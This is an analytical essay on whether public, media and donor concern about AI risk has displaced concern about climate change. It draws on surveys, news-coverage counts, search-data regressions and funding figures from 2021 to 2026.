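The question also measured how participants ranked risks rather than how much they worried about each one. In 2025, participants chose, from a list of 25 risks, the five they thought could have the most impact over the next five to ten years. Their first choice received five points, their second four, and so on down to one.

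### What a lower rank can mean

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people for their top worry, and 40 name climate change. Those 40 each rate their worry about the climate at 8 out of 10 and their worry about AI at 5. A year later, 15 of the 40 rate their worry about AI at 9. Only 25 people now name climate change as their top worry, although nobody's climate rating has changed.

But the count would also have fallen to 25 if the fifteen had a fixed amount of worry and had moved some of it from the climate to AI:

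| | At the start | AI worry is added | AI worry replaces climate worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who name climate change first | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| The fifteen people's AI rating | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| The fifteen people's climate rating | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Average climate rating of all 40 | 8 | 8 | 7.25 |

A pollster who asks only for a top worry doesn't collect the ratings needed to tell which of these happened. A ranking can also hide crowding out. If all 40 people moved one point of worry from the climate to AI, they would rate the climate at 7 and AI at 6, and all of them would still name climate change first. So the AXA results don't prove that AI displaced climate concern among the experts, or that it didn't among the public.

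In AXA's 2025 report, 55 per cent of experts put climate change in their top five risks, down from 63 per cent in 2024. Each expert chose five risks, so the shares for all risks add up to 500 per cent, and the eight points that climate lost had to go to other risks. Some may have gone to AI, but AI was fourth in both years. Macroeconomic risks returned to the top ten, which AXA attributed to tariffs and trade wars, and geopolitical instability overtook climate change among experts in Europe. Since 2024 had been the hottest year on record, AXA thought the experts had become more concerned about these other risks, not less concerned about the climate. That is plausible, but AXA inferred it from the weather rather than from anything the experts said.

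AXA's summary of the 2026 results gives climate change's rank but not the share of experts who chose it. The list of risks also shrank from 25 to 20 that year. In 2025, someone worried about AI could choose "AI and big data", "disruptive technologies", "ethical risks regarding the use of technology" or "risks related to smart and autonomous systems". If AXA dropped any of the last three or merged them into the first, "AI and big data" would have gained votes even if no one had become more worried about AI.

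The closest thing to a rating in these reports is the share of people who feel vulnerable to climate change in their daily lives.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's rank among experts | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| Experts who feel vulnerable to climate change | 70% | 66% | 63% |
| AI's rank among the public | 10th | 7th | 2nd |
| Public who feel vulnerable to climate change | 77% | 75% | 76% |

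AI rose eight places in the public's ranking of risks in two years, while the share of the public who felt vulnerable to climate change barely changed. Among experts, that share fell by seven percentage points, but four of those points came before AI began to rise in the ranking. This evidence is weaker because the 2025 figures covered only people who ranked climate change among their top five risks, which excluded anyone who had replaced it with AI.

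### Worry about AI and the climate since 2020

Polls that ask about each worry separately give better evidence. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* reports a survey of 29,565 people in 31 countries and territories, taken in July and August 2023, just after the first burst of alarm about AI. In that survey, 64 per cent called climate change a very serious problem, and 26 per cent said the same of AI. These figures are only a starting point, but they show how far concern about AI had to rise to match concern about climate change, and that it could have doubled without concern about climate change falling.

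The longest series on AI comes from the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, but some more specific fears have grown since. The share of respondents who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

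Americans' worry about climate change has stayed close to its peak. In 2026, 44 per cent of American adults told Gallup they worried about it "a great deal", two points below the record of 46 per cent in 2020 (Jones, 2026, *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*).

We can use these figures to estimate how much displacement is possible. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 15 percentage points. Suppose that everyone who became concerned about AI stopped worrying a great deal about the climate. Only about 46 per cent of them would have had that much climate worry to lose, so the expected fall is:

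15 × 0.46 ≈ 7 percentage points

Gallup measured a fall of two points. It usually interviews about 1,000 people, so the difference between two polls has a margin of error of roughly four points, and the true fall could have been as large as six. This is just enough precision to rule out complete displacement, but not displacement half as strong, which would have lowered climate worry by three or four points. The comparison also starts in the year when climate worry was highest, which makes a fall more likely regardless of AI.

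Without AI, climate worry might also have reached 50 per cent after several very hot years. The figures make a collapse in climate worry very unlikely, but they can't rule out that concern about AI prevented a rise.

They also predate the alarm of September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned at the end of that month about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A Politico poll, described in Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (2026), found that about two thirds of respondents thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Gallup normally asks about the climate in March, so its 2027 poll should offer the first good comparison with climate concern before the alarm.

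### Third place in a year when most fears fell

Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about dozens of fears and ranks them by the share who are "afraid" or "very afraid". In October 2026, Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that "we're more afraid of AI than we are of climate change". Fear that AI will harm the political process ranked third and fear that it will hurt the economy ranked seventh, both well above climate change.

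Chapman asks people to rate each fear, so we can look at the percentages as well as the ranks. The 2026 figures below come from *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!* (Ayhan, 2026), a Turkish translation of a report on the survey. The earlier figures come from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

| Afraid or very afraid of | 2025 | 2026 |
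|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| The US joining another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| AI harming the political process | new in 2026 | 51.9% |
| Loved ones becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| AI hurting the economy | new in 2026 | 49.7% |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |

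AI came third partly because other fears had fallen. In 2025, a fear shared by 51.9 per cent of people would not have made the top ten. Biological warfare entered the top ten even though the share of people who feared it fell by four percentage points. Ashley Kranjac, one of the Chapman researchers, warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story", since many fears had declined, including fear of air pollution.

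The declines in fear of corruption, illness and financial collapse are consistent with a finite pool of worry, in which new fears about AI displaced older ones, but they could have other causes. The two AI questions in the table were new in 2026, so nobody knows how much those fears had grown since 2025. Fear of a world war did grow, and could have displaced other fears just as easily. A change in who answered the survey could also have lowered most of the figures at once.

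Between Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and the 2025 survey, fear of climate change "impacting where I live" rose from 38.4 to 41.5 per cent, and fear of AI replacing people at work rose from 46.8 to 49.2 per cent. Marketplace reported that in 2026 fear of AI replacing people at work ranked just below fear of climate change. Climate change had therefore overtaken the one AI fear that Chapman had also asked about the year before, contrary to what the headlines implied.

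The questionnaire may partly explain that reversal. People who can say they fear AI's effects on politics, the economy and the environment may feel less need to say they fear its effect on jobs. Chapman also collected its answers in the spring, and none of the AI fears that made the news was about human extinction or loss of control. The survey is better evidence of ordinary political and economic fears of AI than of fear of catastrophe.

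### War, prices and party

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, found that concern about the environment had fallen among experts. The Forum surveyed more than 1,300 of them about risks in the current year, over the next two years and over the next ten.

Scoop's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), a copy of the Forum's press release, shows extreme weather dropping from second place to fourth in the two-year outlook and pollution from sixth to ninth. Critical change to Earth systems fell seven places and biodiversity loss fell five. All the environmental risks also received lower severity scores, so they fell in absolute terms as well as in rank.

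AI is unlikely to be why environmental risks lost ground in the two-year outlook. The World Economic Forum reported that harmful outcomes of AI ranked only 30th over two years but fifth over ten. If AI were displacing environmental concern, the ten-year outlook should show it most clearly, but the Forum found that environmental risks remained the top priorities there.

The risks that rose over two years were mainly geopolitical and economic. Eco-Business' *Geoeconomic conflict overshadows climate in WEF risk report* (2026) reports that the use of trade, sanctions and investment as weapons climbed eight places to first, with armed conflict between states close behind. AI may still have played a small part, since misinformation ranked second and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI can make both worse.

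War was also prominent in the United Nations survey in which climate inaction stayed first. Of the stakeholders surveyed, 36 per cent expected a large-scale war within a year. If AI drew concern away from anything in this survey, it was more likely pandemics than climate change, because the perceived importance of pandemics fell the most. But pandemics would probably have fallen in the ranking anyway, six years after COVID-19.

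Climate change could have lost its first place in that survey if a modest amount of concern had shifted to AI. The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report*, apparently the previous edition, gave climate inaction an importance score of 37.2, only slightly above large-scale pollution at 36.0.

Christopher Bader, who leads the Chapman survey, thought the United States' 2026 conflict with Iran had increased Americans' fear of a world war. The Forum's experts were concerned about the cost of living, and E&E News found Washington preoccupied with energy costs. A fall in climate concern in 2026 could therefore have at least three causes other than AI.

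Other causes raise climate concern. In September 2026, after the hottest summer on record, two thirds of Americans said climate change was increasing the risk of respiratory diseases and of illnesses linked to heat and insects (Rozansky, 2026, *In Hottest Summer on Record*). A summer like that could keep climate worry high and so hide some crowding out.

Party politics makes national averages harder to read, because a fall in worry among Republicans can cancel out a rise among Democrats. But differences between groups can also help to identify AI's effect. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell between 2025 and 2026, and that some groups lost much more of it than others:

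| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 31% | 27% |
| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 30% | 20% |
| Republicans | 41% | 35% |

If distrust of AI displaces worry about the climate, that worry should have fallen most among young adults, whose trust in AI fell most. War and high prices affect older people too, so they give less reason to expect such an age gap. Gallup asks about both subjects and records people's ages, so its polls offer an easy way to test this. Young adults are also a good group to study because they tend to worry about the climate more than older people do, so their worry has more room to fall.

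### Do people who fear AI worry less about the climate?

National totals don't show whether the people who fear AI are the same people who worry about the climate. They do set a minimum for how many hold both views. If 73 per cent of Americans are concerned that AI threatens human survival, and 67 per cent think climate change is making people ill, then at least 40 per cent must be in both groups:

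73 + 67 − 100 = 40

If the two views were unrelated, about 49 per cent would hold both (0.73 × 0.67). A smaller overlap would mean that people who fear AI are less likely than others to see climate change as a danger to health, and a larger one would mean that they are more likely to. The true figure could be anything from 40 to 67 per cent, so many people hold both views, but these polls can't show whether the overlap is smaller or larger than 49 per cent. Also, the question about illness measures what people believe, and someone can believe that climate change is a danger to health without worrying much about it.

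To calculate the correlation between concern about climate change and concern about AI, a pollster needs each person to rate both. Asking people to pick a fixed number of risks from a list creates a negative correlation even between unrelated worries. If AXA's experts had picked their five risks from the 25 at random, an expert who picked climate change would have had four choices left for the other 24 risks, and so a 17 per cent chance of also picking AI. An expert who didn't pick climate change would have had five choices for those 24, and so a 21 per cent chance. Those who picked climate change would seem less concerned about AI only because they had used one of their choices.

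Ratings tend to produce the opposite error, because people who are anxious in general rate every threat high. Party differences can add to this error. Republicans trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than any other political group does, and they worry less than Democrats about the climate, so distrust of AI and worry about the climate would be correlated even if neither affected the other. To be useful, a correlation would have to be measured among people of the same party with similar levels of general anxiety.

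*The Effects of Generation Anxiety on Post-Secondary Mental Health Outcomes* (Tahir, 2025) measured climate, AI and financial anxiety in the same 586 students, using a separate questionnaire for each. Financial anxiety was the strongest predictor of depression, general anxiety and stress, but climate and AI anxiety also contributed. In their written answers, students mentioned money, environmental damage and AI's effect on job security.

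This suggests that young people can be troubled by both subjects, but it is little evidence about fear of catastrophe. The students who wrote about AI's effect on their job prospects were describing more an economic worry than a fear of extinction. Tahir also surveyed the students only once, so the study can't show whether anyone's climate anxiety changed as their AI anxiety grew.

### When worry about AI is worry about the environment

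Polls usually treat AI and climate change as separate items, but for many people they overlap. In September 2025 the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute surveyed 3,154 American adults. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reported that 72 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. The share who were very or extremely concerned was larger than for any of the other industries in the comparison:

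| Industry | Very or extremely concerned about its environmental impact |
|---|---|
| AI | 41% |
| Cryptocurrency | 29% |
| Meat production | 29% |
| Air travel | 23% |

Some of the worry that polls record under "AI" is therefore environmental. If someone who has always worried about emissions puts AI at the top of a list because of its power stations, the pollster records a drop in concern about climate change, although that person's concern hasn't fallen and may have grown. Chapman avoided some of this confusion by asking about "AI hurting the environment" separately. That fear ranked about 19th, slightly above climate change.

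The overlap also makes a positive correlation between the two worries harder to interpret. It could mean that fear of one danger increases fear of the other, or just that answers to both questions reflect concern about data centres. People who say they worry about AI's environmental impact may also mean local water use, noise or pollution rather than climate change.

The order of the industries suggests that people were not judging them by emissions. Livestock produce more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, while data centres produce about 0.5 per cent of its carbon dioxide emissions. One explanation is that people who dislike AI for other reasons also think worse of its effect on the environment. That would fit Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, in which a warning about electricity use made people more pessimistic about AI in general.

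People who now worry about the environmental effects of data centres may worry less about meat and flights. AP-NORC asked about AI, meat and air travel in the same survey, so repeating those questions would show whether concern about meat and air travel falls as concern about AI rises. A poll that asked only about "climate change" could miss such a shift, because people might be just as worried about the climate but blame a different industry.

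## Whether AI displaces climate in the news and in online searches

If alarm about AI displaces climate change anywhere, the news is one of the most likely places, because space and reporters' time are limited there, while worry may have no fixed limit. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, put an American network's evening news at about 22 minutes without commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories. The front page of the New York Times had room for seven or eight. Websites can always add pages, but adding reporters is harder, and a reporter who spends the day on rogue AI agents can't spend it on a drought.

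### How issues compete for space

In the influential public arenas model, published in 1988 by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, social problems compete for attention in places such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, which might be column inches, airtime, committee hearings or staff. There are always more problems than the arenas can carry, so a problem's prominence depends on its competitors as well as on the harm it does. Drama and novelty help a problem get attention, while repetition makes people tire of it. People in one arena also watch the others, so a problem that drops out of the newspapers may get less attention in the legislature too.

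Hilgartner and Bosk thought individuals had limits too, attending first to problems that affect them directly and having only a little "surplus compassion" for the rest. For most readers, AI catastrophe and climate change probably both draw on that surplus, which would make them close competitors.

Zhu turned this kind of competition into an equation for public opinion. With climate change and AI as the only two issues, it is roughly:

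change in share naming climate = b × (climate news × share naming AI) − c × (AI news × share naming climate)

The first product represents people who switch from AI to climate change as the top problem because of climate news, and the second represents people who switch the other way because of AI news. If few people name climate change as the top problem to begin with, AI news can't cause many people to switch from it.

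Zhu tested the model on the American budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using 48 weeks of news and polls from 1990 and 1991. News about the war led people who had been naming the deficit in polls to name the war instead, and news about the deficit had the opposite effect. But news about either issue increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the effects on the economy.

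Zhu concluded that issues usually compete, since four of the six relationships went in the predicted direction, but only two of those four were statistically significant. The polls also asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, so one issue could hardly rise without another falling. The study is therefore better evidence that news changes people's priorities than that their attention is limited.

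In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park later found displacement in online news, blogs and tweets after South Korea's 2014 Sewol ferry disaster. These media aren't limited by page space or airtime, so the competition between topics doesn't seem to depend on those limits.

The most relevant study of environmental news is the Swedish media researcher Monika Djerf-Pierre's 2012 analysis of three decades of television news. It compared attention to the environment with attention to other issues, and found that news about the economy and war crowded out environmental stories in times of crisis.

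In a companion study, Djerf-Pierre examined every environmental story on Sweden's main public news programme from 1961 to 2010. Heavy coverage of one environmental issue didn't crowd out the others, and attention to them tended to rise together. AI catastrophe may therefore compete with climate change for coverage if editors treat it as a technology story, but it might increase climate coverage if they treat it as one of several threats to civilisation.

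Other research supports the finding about the economy. *Media coverage of climate change*, a cross-country study, linked rising unemployment to less climate coverage. The Conversation reported that economic coverage on Britain's main evening bulletins grew between 2007 and 2014, while coverage of environmental issues almost disappeared.

### AI and climate coverage since 2021

Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, used the Media Cloud database to compare how often more than 1,600 English-language news outlets mentioned AI and climate change. From January 2025 to June 2026, about 10 per cent of stories mentioned AI and about 2 per cent mentioned climate change.

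Only about 0.05 per cent mentioned both AI and climate change. If the two subjects appeared independently, the overlap would be four times as large (0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2 per cent). In Zhu's study, war news increased coverage of the recession because reporters connected the two. AI news adds hardly any coverage of climate change in this way, despite the arguments about data centres.

FAIR, an American media watchdog, used the same database to search 248 American outlets. Climate change appeared in 2.4 per cent of their stories in 2021, 1.3 per cent in 2025 and 1.1 per cent in the first three months of 2026, according to Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026).

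If AI went from none of the news in 2021 to 10 per cent in 2025, and took space from every other subject in proportion, climate's share would have dropped by a tenth, from 2.4 to about 2.2 per cent. By this rough estimate, AI could explain only about a fifth of the actual fall. It could explain more if it takes space mainly from science and environment reporting. Warnings of catastrophe must explain less than AI as a whole, since Simon counted every story that mentioned AI, including those about products and share prices.

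The timing also suggests that something other than AI started the decline. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), at the University of Colorado Boulder, counts stories that mention "climate change" or "global warming" in 59 countries. MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) ranks 2021 as the year with the most coverage since 2004, followed by 2022 and 2023. Coverage in 2025 was 14 per cent lower than in 2024 and 38 per cent lower than in 2021, so it had already fallen about 28 per cent by 2024.

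Climate coverage peaked with the Glasgow climate conference in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alarm about AI first surged in 2023, which still had the third-highest climate coverage on record. So AI didn't start the decline, though it could have deepened it later.

MeCCO's monthly summaries for 2026 compare each month's newspaper coverage with the same month in 2025:

| Month of 2026 | Change in climate coverage from a year earlier |
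|---|---|
| January | −42% |
| February | −31% |
| March | −38% |
| April | −33% |
| May | −28% |
| June | −13% |
| July | −9% |
| August | −2% |

January looks especially bad in comparison with January 2025, when the Los Angeles fires pushed coverage up. But MeCCO's month-to-month changes imply that climate coverage grew by about 28 per cent between March and June and was about 50 per cent higher in August than in March. Simon describes AI's share as hovering around 10 per cent throughout the period to June. If AI coverage had been displacing climate coverage, climate coverage shouldn't have recovered until AI coverage shrank.

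Europe's heatwaves and drought probably caused much of the recovery, and they may also have hidden some displacement of climate news by AI. August 2026 was the hottest August on record and ended with deadly floods in Nepal and Tibet, yet newspapers mentioned climate change slightly less often than in August 2025. AI may be one reason, and smaller newsrooms may be another.

### How far to trust the counts

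*The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (Mooney, 2025) describes several problems with MeCCO's data. MeCCO searches for only two terms, so it misses stories that contain neither, such as some about Britain's "net zero" policy. In Spanish newspapers, adding terms such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" changed the count by 11.9 per cent. MeCCO also doesn't adjust for how many articles each newspaper publishes, so a newspaper's climate count can fall simply because it is publishing less overall.

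FAIR's figures avoid that last problem because they are shares of all stories, and they still show a fall of nearly half. The choice of starting year is harder to correct for. Climate coverage was unusually high in 2021 because the Biden administration put so much emphasis on the postponed Glasgow conference, so any comparison with that year exaggerates the decline. For example, the New York Times published 646 articles that mentioned climate change or global warming in October 2021, just before the conference, and 221 in January 2026.

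Mooney found that by mid-2025 the fall was clear in Europe, North America and Oceania, but not in Africa, Asia or Latin America. This pattern fits explanations such as the war in Ukraine and American politics. It might also fit displacement by AI, if newspapers in richer countries wrote more about AI than those elsewhere.

### The stories that took the space

People who study climate coverage mostly blame politics and war for its decline. In CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026), MeCCO's leader, Max Boykoff, cited "finite news space", the many stories from the Trump administration, newsroom cuts, tired readers and the politicisation of climate science. Grist (2026) added the war with Iran and the release of three million pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein. Neither named AI as a cause. Kulikova and Boykoff (2026), in *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent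 ailleurs*, wrote more generally that political, economic, cultural and social issues had eclipsed the climate.

These are informed judgements, not measurements of which stories replaced which. They leave out a subject that appears in a tenth of all stories, which seems odd, especially for anyone who thinks news space is finite. One possible reason is that much AI coverage runs on the business and technology pages, where it wouldn't compete with climate for the front page. Researchers could check this by counting AI and climate stories on front pages and in the first ten minutes of bulletins, as Zhu's approach suggests.

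The public has noticed the decline, whatever its cause. Grist reports that the share of Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least once a week fell from 35 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in December 2025. Leiserowitz, whose team at Yale collects these figures, said that the number of people worried about global warming had hardly changed, but that other issues had "leapfrogged" climate change, which ranked 24th of 25 among voters' priorities. As on Twitter during the pandemic, attention fell much further than worry did.

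### From the climate desk to the AI desk?

Staffing could be clearer evidence of displacement than story counts, because an editor who moves a reporter from climate to AI is directly choosing one subject over the other. Mooney, then at the Washington Post, recalls a similar shift, when he and many other climate reporters switched to covering COVID-19.

American newsrooms have cut many climate jobs since late 2025. Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026) describes three cases:

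- CBS News cut all but one of its climate reporters in late 2025 and laid off the last one in April 2026.
- The Washington Post laid off 14 climate journalists in February, or 74 per cent of its climate desk.
- NPR, the American public radio network, cut two climate jobs in May after losing federal funding. The remaining eight climate staff joined its national desk.

*Making the environment beat GA reporting hurts those most at-risk* (Mahoney, 2026) criticised newsrooms for folding climate into general reporting in this way. But none of the three newsrooms appears to have moved resources from climate to AI. The Post was laying off almost half its newsroom at the time, and CBS had new owners and a new editor-in-chief. The Post did cut its climate desk more deeply than the newsroom as a whole, which suggests that its managers had lowered climate's priority as well as saving money. Boykoff told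 Grist that editors who sense climate fatigue may be "putting people on different beats", but he did not say which beats.

An editor could also cut a climate job one year and create an AI job the next, without anyone announcing a transfer. Researchers would need to count both kinds of reporter at the same outlets over several years to detect this. If AI is the cause of the climate cuts, the outlets that hired the most AI reporters should have cut the most climate reporters, after allowing for how much each outlet shrank.

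### An early test with Google searches

Online searches show what people look for, regardless of what editors publish. Erich Grunewald used search data in late 2023 to test the distraction hypothesis. The outcomes he examined all concerned AI, but he recognised that fear of extinction might draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI.

He had to deal with the fact that a big AI news story makes people search for everything connected with AI. Searches for extinction and for algorithmic bias could therefore rise together even if one was taking attention from the other. Grunewald's causal model made three assumptions:

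- Interest in AI generally depends only on outside events.
- Interest in existential risk depends on interest in AI and on other outside events.
- Interest in an outcome, such as algorithmic bias, depends on both kinds of interest and on further outside events.

If these three sets of outside events are unrelated, a regression can estimate the effect of interest in existential risk. In effect, it compares times when people were equally interested in AI but not equally interested in extinction. Grunewald ran it on Google searches from January 2022 onwards, for 14 outcomes. These five had the largest effects or came closest to a clear result:

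| Searches for | Effect of one standard deviation more interest in existential risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

For the other nine, the interval included zero. The effects in the table are also fairly small, since a change of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from an average week to about the 62nd percentile. Copyright provides the best evidence of distraction, but searches for it were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the 2023 alarm than before it. If alarm about extinction did reduce searches for copyright, other causes increased them by more.

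As a check, Grunewald tested whether interest in existential risk increased searches for people who warn about it. It mostly did. For example, it increased searches for the computer scientist Stuart Russell by 0.3 standard deviations. Grunewald still called the results weak evidence, because the model was inaccurate and probably left out other causes.

He also found no sign of distraction in data on Twitter followers and grants. Critics of AI's present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the alarm as before it, and their organisations kept winning grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the second one may reflect priorities from before the alarm.

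### Climate searches as the outcome

The same regression could test whether AI draws attention from the climate:

climate searches = a + b × (searches about existential risk from AI) + c × (searches about AI) + other causes

A negative b would mean alarm about AI crowds out interest in the climate, and a negative c would mean AI does so whether or not it alarms people. Researchers could also run the regression on news coverage, using weekly shares of stories instead of searches.

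Heatwaves, floods, UN conferences and wars also affect how often people search for climate change. Searches for both climate change and AI rise when students start term, which could hide crowding out. If alarm about AI grows in the autumn after a hot summer, it could appear to crowd out interest in the climate that would have faded with the heat anyway. A regression testing for crowding out should therefore control for temperatures, disasters, conferences and the time of year.

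Grunewald's first assumption, that interest in AI can increase interest in extinction but not the reverse, may also fail. In September 2026, news of a resignation over extinction risk probably led many people to search for AI in general. If so, holding AI searches constant would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. They could run the regression with and without AI searches to see how much b changes.

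The hardest problem is that the years from 2022 to 2026 contain about 260 weeks but only two large bursts of alarm about AI. A regression that treats every week as separate evidence would therefore make its estimates look far too precise. One safeguard is to run the same regression on searches that AI alarm shouldn't affect, such as those for recipes. If the coefficient b were −0.3 for recipes, the same figure for climate change would be very weak evidence that AI alarm displaces climate searches.

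A simpler test is to compare September's newspaper coverage of climate with the previous year's. August's was only 2 per cent lower than a year earlier, so a much larger gap in September would suggest that some new story had taken the space. The coming year could also provide evidence against displacement. Forecasters expect a very strong El Niño, a Pacific weather pattern that raises global temperatures, and McKibben told Columbia Journalism Review's *How should we cover the climate story?* that he had no doubt climate coverage would be "at the forefront" within a year. If he is right and AI coverage stays as high as it is now, the news will have had room for both subjects.

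## Whether donors have moved from climate to AI

Someone alarmed by AI might give less to a climate group so they can give to an AI safety group. They might instead save less or take a cheaper holiday, in which case climate groups lose nothing. Economists have mostly studied this choice after disasters, which create a sudden need on a known date.

### What other charities lose after a disaster

Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used American tax records to measure how much people gave after deadly tornadoes. The records cover donations deducted by taxpayers in nearly 27,000 postal areas between 2002 and 2017, when 327 tornadoes each killed at least one person. Tornadoes strike unpredictably, so they could compare giving in the same place in years with and without tornado deaths elsewhere in the state. They focused on people more than 20 miles from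 the tornado's path, because those closer might have lost income or given food and labour instead of money.

Each death raised total donations in these areas by about $2.2 million, with a standard error of $1.1 million, so the true figure could be close to zero or above $4 million. If people had only moved money from one charity to another, the total wouldn't have risen. Charities based in the donors' own areas didn't seem to lose money. In an earlier version of the paper, Deryugina and Marx ruled out a loss to these charities of more than about 16 cents for each extra dollar donated.

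Many climate charities are national, so the result for local charities may not apply to them. The tax data also leave out the roughly 70 per cent of households that don't itemise their deductions. Those households give only about 16 per cent of the money donated, but Deryugina and Marx thought poorer households might have a more fixed budget for charity.

Donors can also change when they give. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) found that major appeals raised donations to the charity behind the appeal, with no matching drop later. People also gave to other charities sooner than they otherwise would have, and gave them less afterwards. The 2017 version of the study followed British donors after six appeals for disasters abroad between 2009 and 2014, and found no net effect on donations to other charities over 20 weeks. So a climate group that checked its income two weeks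 after the AI alarm of September 2026 might have seen a rise that was gone by the new year.

Other studies do find displacement. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues report in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that in the six weeks after foreign disasters, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 per cent and political donations fell by 18.8 per cent. Some people may only have postponed their political donations beyond those six weeks. In many laboratory experiments, people who get a chance to support one charity give less to others. Deryugina and Marx quote a review of the whole literature that called the evidence "decidedly mixed".

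These studies suggest that a new cause can attract new money, at least from households. They are weaker evidence about AI safety, because foundations and very rich people supply most of its funding. A foundation that pays out a set share of its endowment each year can't add a cause without giving less to something else. A tornado is also a brief event, whereas AI safety groups need money for salaries every year.

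### Climate giving kept growing

ClimateWorks, a foundation that advises other climate funders, estimates how much donors worldwide give to cut emissions. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) puts foundations' share at $1.7 billion in 2019, $2.3 billion in 2020, $3.4 billion in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2022. The table continues the series, using *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026) and *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) for 2024.

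The AI figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The 2023 figure covers only three funders. The later figures are the sums of 13 funders' estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where people can fund AI safety projects.

| Year | Climate giving by foundations | All climate giving | AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
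| 2023 | $4.8 billion | $9.3–15.8 billion | $0.08 billion |
| 2024 | $6.0 billion | $11.7–18.4 billion | $0.11 billion |
| 2025 | no total yet | no total yet | $0.57 billion |
| 2026 | no total yet | no total yet | $1.85 billion (expected) |

Part of the jump in AI grants after 2024 comes from a change of definition. The overview counted only work on risks from advanced AI, while Manifund's figure for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, includes grants for other global catastrophic risks. Some money is also counted twice, when one funder gives through another. Even so, AI safety grants have clearly grown several times over.

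Climate giving didn't fall in any year for which ClimateWorks has a total, but it stalled once, in 2022. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023) reported that individuals gave less that year and that a 12 per cent increase from foundations made up for it. The stall came before the first burst of alarm about AI, so the alarm can't have caused it.

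Growth in foundations' climate giving then slowed in 2023, the year of that first burst, from 24 to 14 per cent. At the earlier rate, foundations would have given about $5.2 billion, or $400 million more than they did. The AI safety grants in the table came to about $80 million that year. So even if every one of those dollars had come from a climate budget, AI would explain only a fifth of the shortfall:

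80 ÷ 400 = 20 per cent

Much of that $80 million came from funders who were already supporting AI safety before 2023. Foundations' climate giving also sped up again in 2024, while AI safety grants kept growing.

The same calculation gives a very different result for 2026. AI safety grants should be about $1.74 billion higher than in 2024. That increase equals about 12 per cent of all climate giving in 2024, using the midpoint of ClimateWorks' range, and 29 per cent of climate giving by foundations. Donors could now move enough money from climate to AI safety for the loss to be noticeable, which was hardly possible three years ago.

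There are few signs that donors have moved from climate to AI. Menon told Dooley in June 2026 that climate funding seemed to have held steady or grown in 2025, when AI safety grants rose by over $400 million. Climate funding might have grown faster without AI. If the 2026 totals show a fall, researchers will have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of American politics and the war with Iran.

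### Where the AI money came from

Two funders account for about two thirds of the growth expected between 2025 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is expected to increase its funding from $409 million to $1 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, from nothing to $250 million.

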